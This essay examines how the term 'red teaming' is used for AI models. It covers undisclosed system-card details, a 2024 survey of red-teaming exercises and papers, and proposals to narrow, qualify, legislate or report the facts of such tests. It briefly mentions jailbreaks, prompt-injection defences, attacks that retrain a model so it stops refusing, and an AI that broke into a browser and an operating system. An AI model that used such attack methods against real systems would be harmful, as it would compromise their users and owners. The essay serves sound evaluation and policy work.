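OpenAI published a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards rather than the full report, which it says contains information that attackers could use. It keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private for a similar reason, although it has shown them to selected outsiders for comment. It also withholds the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI likewise mentions protections against prompt injection that it chose not to describe.

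These are good reasons for withholding the wording of a jailbreak or the weak point in a filter, but they're much less convincing for the basic facts of an exercise. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that 30 people took part or that they worked for six weeks, and OpenAI published facts of that kind about GPT-4o. The time needed for a successful attack is more sensitive, since a short time might encourage people to try. But the British government has published such times for AISI's tests without naming the models, so a developer could find a way to publish them too.

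Confidentiality may explain some of the gaps. A red teaming firm may not want criminals to know that its computers hold working jailbreaks, and developers' contracts with outside testers often restrict what either side can reveal. Yet OpenAI names SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research and Gray Swan in the same card, and reports how long Apollo had. It leaves the four jailbreak testers anonymous without giving a separate reason. Readers therefore can't check whether these testers had the right expertise, depend on OpenAI for most of their income, or would describe their results the same way OpenAI does.

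## Proposals to fix the meaning of the term

Suppose the developer of the pharmacy chain's model writes in its system card that "the model underwent extensive red teaming before release". People who find such sentences unhelpful have four main remedies to choose from. They could reserve the term for imitating an adversary, put a qualifier in front of it, keep it out of laws and name the required tests instead, or leave it alone and have developers report the facts of each exercise. The developer's sentence would change as follows, with invented facts in the last row:

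| Remedy | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Reserve the term | The same sentence, but only if testers had imitated an attacker |
| Require a qualifier | "The model underwent extensive safeguard red teaming before release" |
| Name the test in law | Whatever it likes, as long as it has also done, say, a test of the model's biological capabilities without safeguards |
| Report the facts | "Twelve outside chemists spent 400 hours attacking the release version with its safeguards on, and got usable answers to 9 of 50 requests" |

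Some of the demand for a fixed meaning comes from developers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) analysed the comments NIST received after it asked the public in December 2023 how to carry out its work under Executive Order 14110. Google complained that people often used "red teaming" as a catch-all for AI safety testing, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable asked for global standards and aligned definitions. But many of those who wanted a standard definition also supplied their own. Hugging Face's definition specified that prompts should look like ordinary language.

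### What the 2024 survey found

Feffer and colleagues also searched reports and news stories for exercises that had been called red teaming. They found six with enough public detail to analyse: Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two exercises by Anthropic, and the DEF CON contest. Hoda Heidari, a co-author, described the same six at the Carnegie Mellon workshop.

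The exercises differed in purpose. One of Anthropic's investigated national security risks, but most had much broader aims. Some of Microsoft's early work aimed more to find out what the base model could do than to stress test it.

Testers also had different amounts of time and access. Crowdworkers and members of the public used the models much as a customer would, for 30 to 50 minutes per task, while some experts had months to work and a version without safety guardrails. Researchers who used one language model to attack another usually needed full access to the target's parameters.

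Reporting was the least consistent part of the exercises. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six and the full set of attacks from only one, and they never gave the complete cost. All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model, but it was often unclear whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only what companies disclosed, so the companies may have done more than it shows.

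They then classified 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking. In 20, people wrote the attacks by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used search programs that kept altering a prompt until it worked, and 28 attacked a particular weak point, such as the training data or poor support for some languages. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private information.

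Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers neglect the clearer harms. This conclusion depends on a debatable classification, since they count a request for bomb-making instructions as a disputed risk, although many developers insist that their models should never answer one. The variety of methods is better evidence for their main complaint, that the papers do not agree on a definition of red teaming.

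Their answer is a *question bank*, a list of questions for organisers to work through:

- Before the exercise: Which version of the model will the team test, and with which guardrails? Who might cause harm, and how? Why look for this weakness rather than another? What would count as success? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook?
- During it: Do the testers' time and computing power resemble a real adversary's? What instructions, access and tools do they have?
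- Afterwards: Who will see the findings, and why withhold any of them? What did the exercise cost? Who is responsible for the repairs, and how will anyone check that they work?

The question bank's main advantage is probably that organisers could answer every question without settling what red teaming means. But they could also keep all their answers private.

### Reserving the term for imitating an adversary

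Microsoft's red team uses a definition close to the narrow one. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the core of AI red teaming as emulating real-world attacks against complete systems. The Frontier Model Forum, in its taxonomy of biological safety evaluations, calls red team exercises "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive" and lists benchmarks separately. Neither group is trying to stop others from using the term more loosely.

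If everyone adopted this meaning, the developer couldn't use "red teaming" to describe running a stored list of questions or a two-week trial with parents. It might also take on some duties. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to copy the mutual accountability of cybersecurity, where the organisation being tested gives good-faith testers reasonable legal protection and the testers report what they find. They complain that AI red teams often have no explicit arrangements of this kind.

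Limiting the term to exercises that imitate an attacker would exclude tests of ordinary questions, such as one about a child's fever. Some of Microsoft's own exercises, such as the one on gender bias in an image generator, would need another name. The limit would also exclude most of what Majumdar and colleagues, who regard red teaming as a critical thinking exercise, want the term to include. The excluded work could in principle continue under a different label. Schwartz and colleagues, for instance, use "field testing" for observing regular use and "red teaming" for adversarial use. But a manager who has a budget for red teaming may not have one for field testing.

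Under the narrow meaning, a reader of the developer's sentence still wouldn't know what kind of attacker the testers had imitated. Some papers in the 2024 survey assume an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assume one who can poison the training data or run a copy of the model without its safety training.

*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the term as "third-party safety and security evaluation". That excludes most of what developers do with their own staff, but it would include a benchmark run by outsiders. Because proposals narrow the term in different ways, a company could satisfy CISA's definition and fail Microsoft's, or the reverse.

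### Requiring a qualifier

Several organisations already add a qualifier to "red teaming". OpenAI, Mozilla and the Consumer Technology Association wanted to separate model red teaming from system red teaming in their comments to NIST. OpenAI explained that it would red team ChatGPT again after changing the interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish expert, public and automated red teaming. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the phrase "AI security red-teaming competitions" for contests in which participants develop new attacks against models and defences.

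These labels are better than the bare term, but they describe different things. "System" describes what the testers attacked, "expert" who they were, and "security" the kind of failure they were looking for. A developer that tried to cover everything would have to write something like "external expert system-level safeguard red teaming for chemical weapons". That label is accurate but too long to repeat, so people writing press releases and headlines would soon drop the qualifiers.

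If a report on a red-teaming exercise has room for only one detail about it, that should probably be the question the exercise was meant to answer, since the same result means different things in a capability test and a safeguard test. The Frontier Model Forum's general taxonomy of safety evaluations distinguishes *maximal capability evaluations*, which assess the most a model can do before its guardrails are in place, from *safeguard evaluations*, which are done after the guardrails are added.

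Even the Forum has not used the term consistently. According to its list of publications, it issued its general and biological taxonomies on the same day in December 2024. The biological taxonomy requires red teaming to be adversarial and interactive. The general one borrows the executive order's phrase about a structured effort to find flaws, and adds only that red teaming is "usually" more adversarial than a capability evaluation.

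Qualifiers also need to be clear. OpenAI's phrase about "targeted red-teaming" for biology and cybersecurity capabilities had two qualifiers, but it still left unclear whether the testers had measured capabilities or attacked safeguards.

### Naming the test in law

Few people explicitly propose that legislators drop the term. Feffer and colleagues doubt that it is concrete enough to build regulatory requirements on, but they ask for better guidance on red teaming rather than for laws that avoid the term. The approach is used more often than it is advocated. For example, the EU's code of practice regulates the testers' skills, time and access without defining red teaming.

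A legislature could use the Frontier Model Forum's names for the tests it requires, although the Forum doesn't suggest this. The law might require a maximal capability evaluation and a safeguard evaluation of every very powerful model, and an uplift study if the results were alarming. A developer could still say that its model had undergone extensive red teaming, but that would no longer help it show compliance.

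To keep developers from relying only on a stored list of questions, a law would have to name the test's method as well as its purpose, for example by requiring people to adapt their attacks to the model's replies. In its biological taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum counts a benchmark of harmful questions that a model should refuse as a kind of safeguard evaluation. A developer told to perform a "safeguard evaluation" could therefore run only a benchmark of this kind.

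More detailed laws go out of date faster. The Forum's general taxonomy gives prompt engineering as the main tool for safeguard evaluations. Seven months later, the EU's code of practice also mentioned attacks that retrain a model so that it stops refusing. A statute that had copied the Forum's description would already have been outdated. Specified tests are also poor at finding harms that nobody has identified, so a legislature would also need to require some open-ended searching.

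### Standards in progress

A law can stay current by referring to a technical standard that experts can revise. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC registered a project on red teaming in April 2025. The scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* includes definitions and terminology, ways to plan and carry out an exercise, and procedures for documenting and reporting the findings. The standard could therefore provide a definition of the term, a text for laws to cite and a format for reports. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as an approved work item on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

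The document will apply to all types of AI system, which addresses CSET's earlier objection that prompt-based definitions exclude systems that don't use prompts. But a definition that covers both a chatbot and a program that flags suspicious card payments may have to be rather general.

A further part is already in preparation. Singapore announced its proposal on 20 April 2026, according to Indiplomacy (2026), aiming to make results more consistent and comparable. BSI's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* covers quality, including safety, and lists red teaming as one method. It builds on Part 7 and relies on that document to define red teaming. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* describes red teaming as "where ethical hackers simulate cyberattacks", which fits poorly with assessing the quality of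 a chatbot's writing.

NIST completed a narrower task in its 2025 guidelines on adversarial machine learning, which set out names for attacks on AI systems and for ways to reduce them. A developer could use those names to describe what its red team tried, whatever it called the overall exercise.

### Reporting the facts

The last remedy leaves people free to use the word badly. Chouldechova and colleagues, who use it broadly themselves, are strict only about what researchers must specify before they compare results. They write the specification as

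M = (s, D, C)

where *s* is the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded, *D* is the range of goals attackers might have and how common each one is, and *C* is the conditions, such as the attackers' resources and information. For the pharmacy's chatbot, *s* might be that a reply contains another customer's prescription. *D* would cover the former husband, the card thief and others in realistic proportions, and *C* might be an ordinary account and 100 attempts.

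A precise definition can still be a bad one. A company could define a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus", to use Chouldechova and colleagues' example, and measure harm perfectly by that definition. But because the definition is precise, a reader could at least see that it was silly.

Feffer and colleagues propose that public reports state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it succeeded by goals and measures set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model went through. This minimum omits two of the most useful items in their own question bank, the version of the model and the guardrails in place. A developer could therefore report all four facts without revealing whether the red team had tested a system similar to the released product.

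In their 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues also ask organisers to describe the instructions given to testers, at least along the thirteen dimensions they identified. They found that the wording of instructions affects results, and they consider results "uninterpretable" without the instructions. That is too strong for a successful attack, which proves that a failure is possible whatever the instructions were. It is much closer to the truth for a success rate or a report that the team found nothing.

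The most developed template is for a related kind of test, benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what developers should report about these benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and condensed their recommendations into a three-page form. Developers should state the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and which results would show that a dangerous capability was present or absent. They should also report how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

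McCaslin and colleagues treat red teaming as a different method with many of the same problems. Most of their form would transfer easily, but a red-teaming version would have to report the number of testers and hours instead of the number of test items, because people who improvise attacks don't start with a fixed list. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which recommendations are hard to carry out. A red-teaming form needs a similar trial before anyone makes it compulsory.

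The standard applies to the report, not the test itself, so a developer could meet it by describing a weak test in detail. That would still be better than just calling the test "extensive", because readers could tell that it was weak.

### When disclosure helps attackers

Publishing details of red teaming can do harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that releasing exact prompts and reusable templates makes misuse easier. It also makes the test less reliable, because the more of the test is public, the harder it is to establish that developers haven't trained their models on it. Google told NIST that developers need not publish many of the weaknesses they find unless users have to act or someone has already exploited them maliciously.

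Some facts about a red-teaming exercise are much safer to publish than others. Feffer and colleagues point out that the cost of an exercise is of little use to a criminal. They also want organisers to list the important risks they knowingly didn't test, but this is harder to defend as a rule without exceptions. Customers need the list to judge whether the exercise covered their own use of the model, and attackers could use it to find risks that nobody has tested.

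Requiring every finding to appear in a public report might also lead engineers to stop suggesting where to attack. The 2024 survey cites an older security paper by Wood and Duggan, who insisted that red teaming is not an audit, because people who think they are being audited share less about their weaknesses.

MLCommons recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer leave sensitive details out of its report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. This seems the best answer available, though readers have to trust the reviewer, and the arrangement works badly if the developer can choose a friendly one.

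### The case for leaving the word loose

CSET expects some ambiguity in a practice that is still developing, especially one that borrows its vocabulary from fields that don't quite match. On this view, a definition written now would favour testers' current practices. McCaslin and colleagues have a similar worry about their own standard, which they call "version 1" and expect to revise.

Loosely organised exercises have also been useful. In each of the six that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Despite their criticism, Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea" that brings many kinds of evaluation together.

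The term "red teaming" is popular. Executive Order 14110 mentioned it eight times. In a 2023 survey of experts, 98 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. A dull phrase like "safeguard evaluation" would plausibly have attracted less attention and money, although it is hard to show that the word itself was responsible for the interest.

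People can easily agree on red teaming when each of them pictures a different exercise. A popular term also draws attention to whatever carries the label, good or bad. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red teaming as the answer to every safety concern verges on security theatre, meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. The case for leaving the term loosely defined is strongest against a rigid definition in a statute, but it has little force against reporting, because a developer can state how many people attacked its model, and for how long, without fixing how red teaming must be done.

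CSET would probably agree. Although it tolerates a vague term, it wants standardised methods, or at least a clear account of what each exercise measures, so that people can compare how well different systems were red teamed.

### Which remedies fit together

The narrow meaning and the umbrella term with qualifiers are the only two proposals that really conflict. If red teaming always means imitating an adversary, "capability red teaming" is a contradiction whenever the testers just use direct questions to test a helpful-only model's knowledge. The umbrella term is more likely to be adopted, because it doesn't require thousands of people to stop using a word they like.

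Publishing basic facts about a test works with either meaning of the term, and so does a law that names the tests it requires. The most practical combination would leave everyday usage alone, have laws name the purpose and method of required tests, and have developers publish the basic facts but give sensitive ones to an outside reviewer. A one-word qualifier would still help in summaries too short to include those facts.

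Developers can start reporting before the ISO document comes out. They should first disclose the version tested and the state of its safeguards, since both can be stated in a sentence with almost no effort and are of little use to an attacker.
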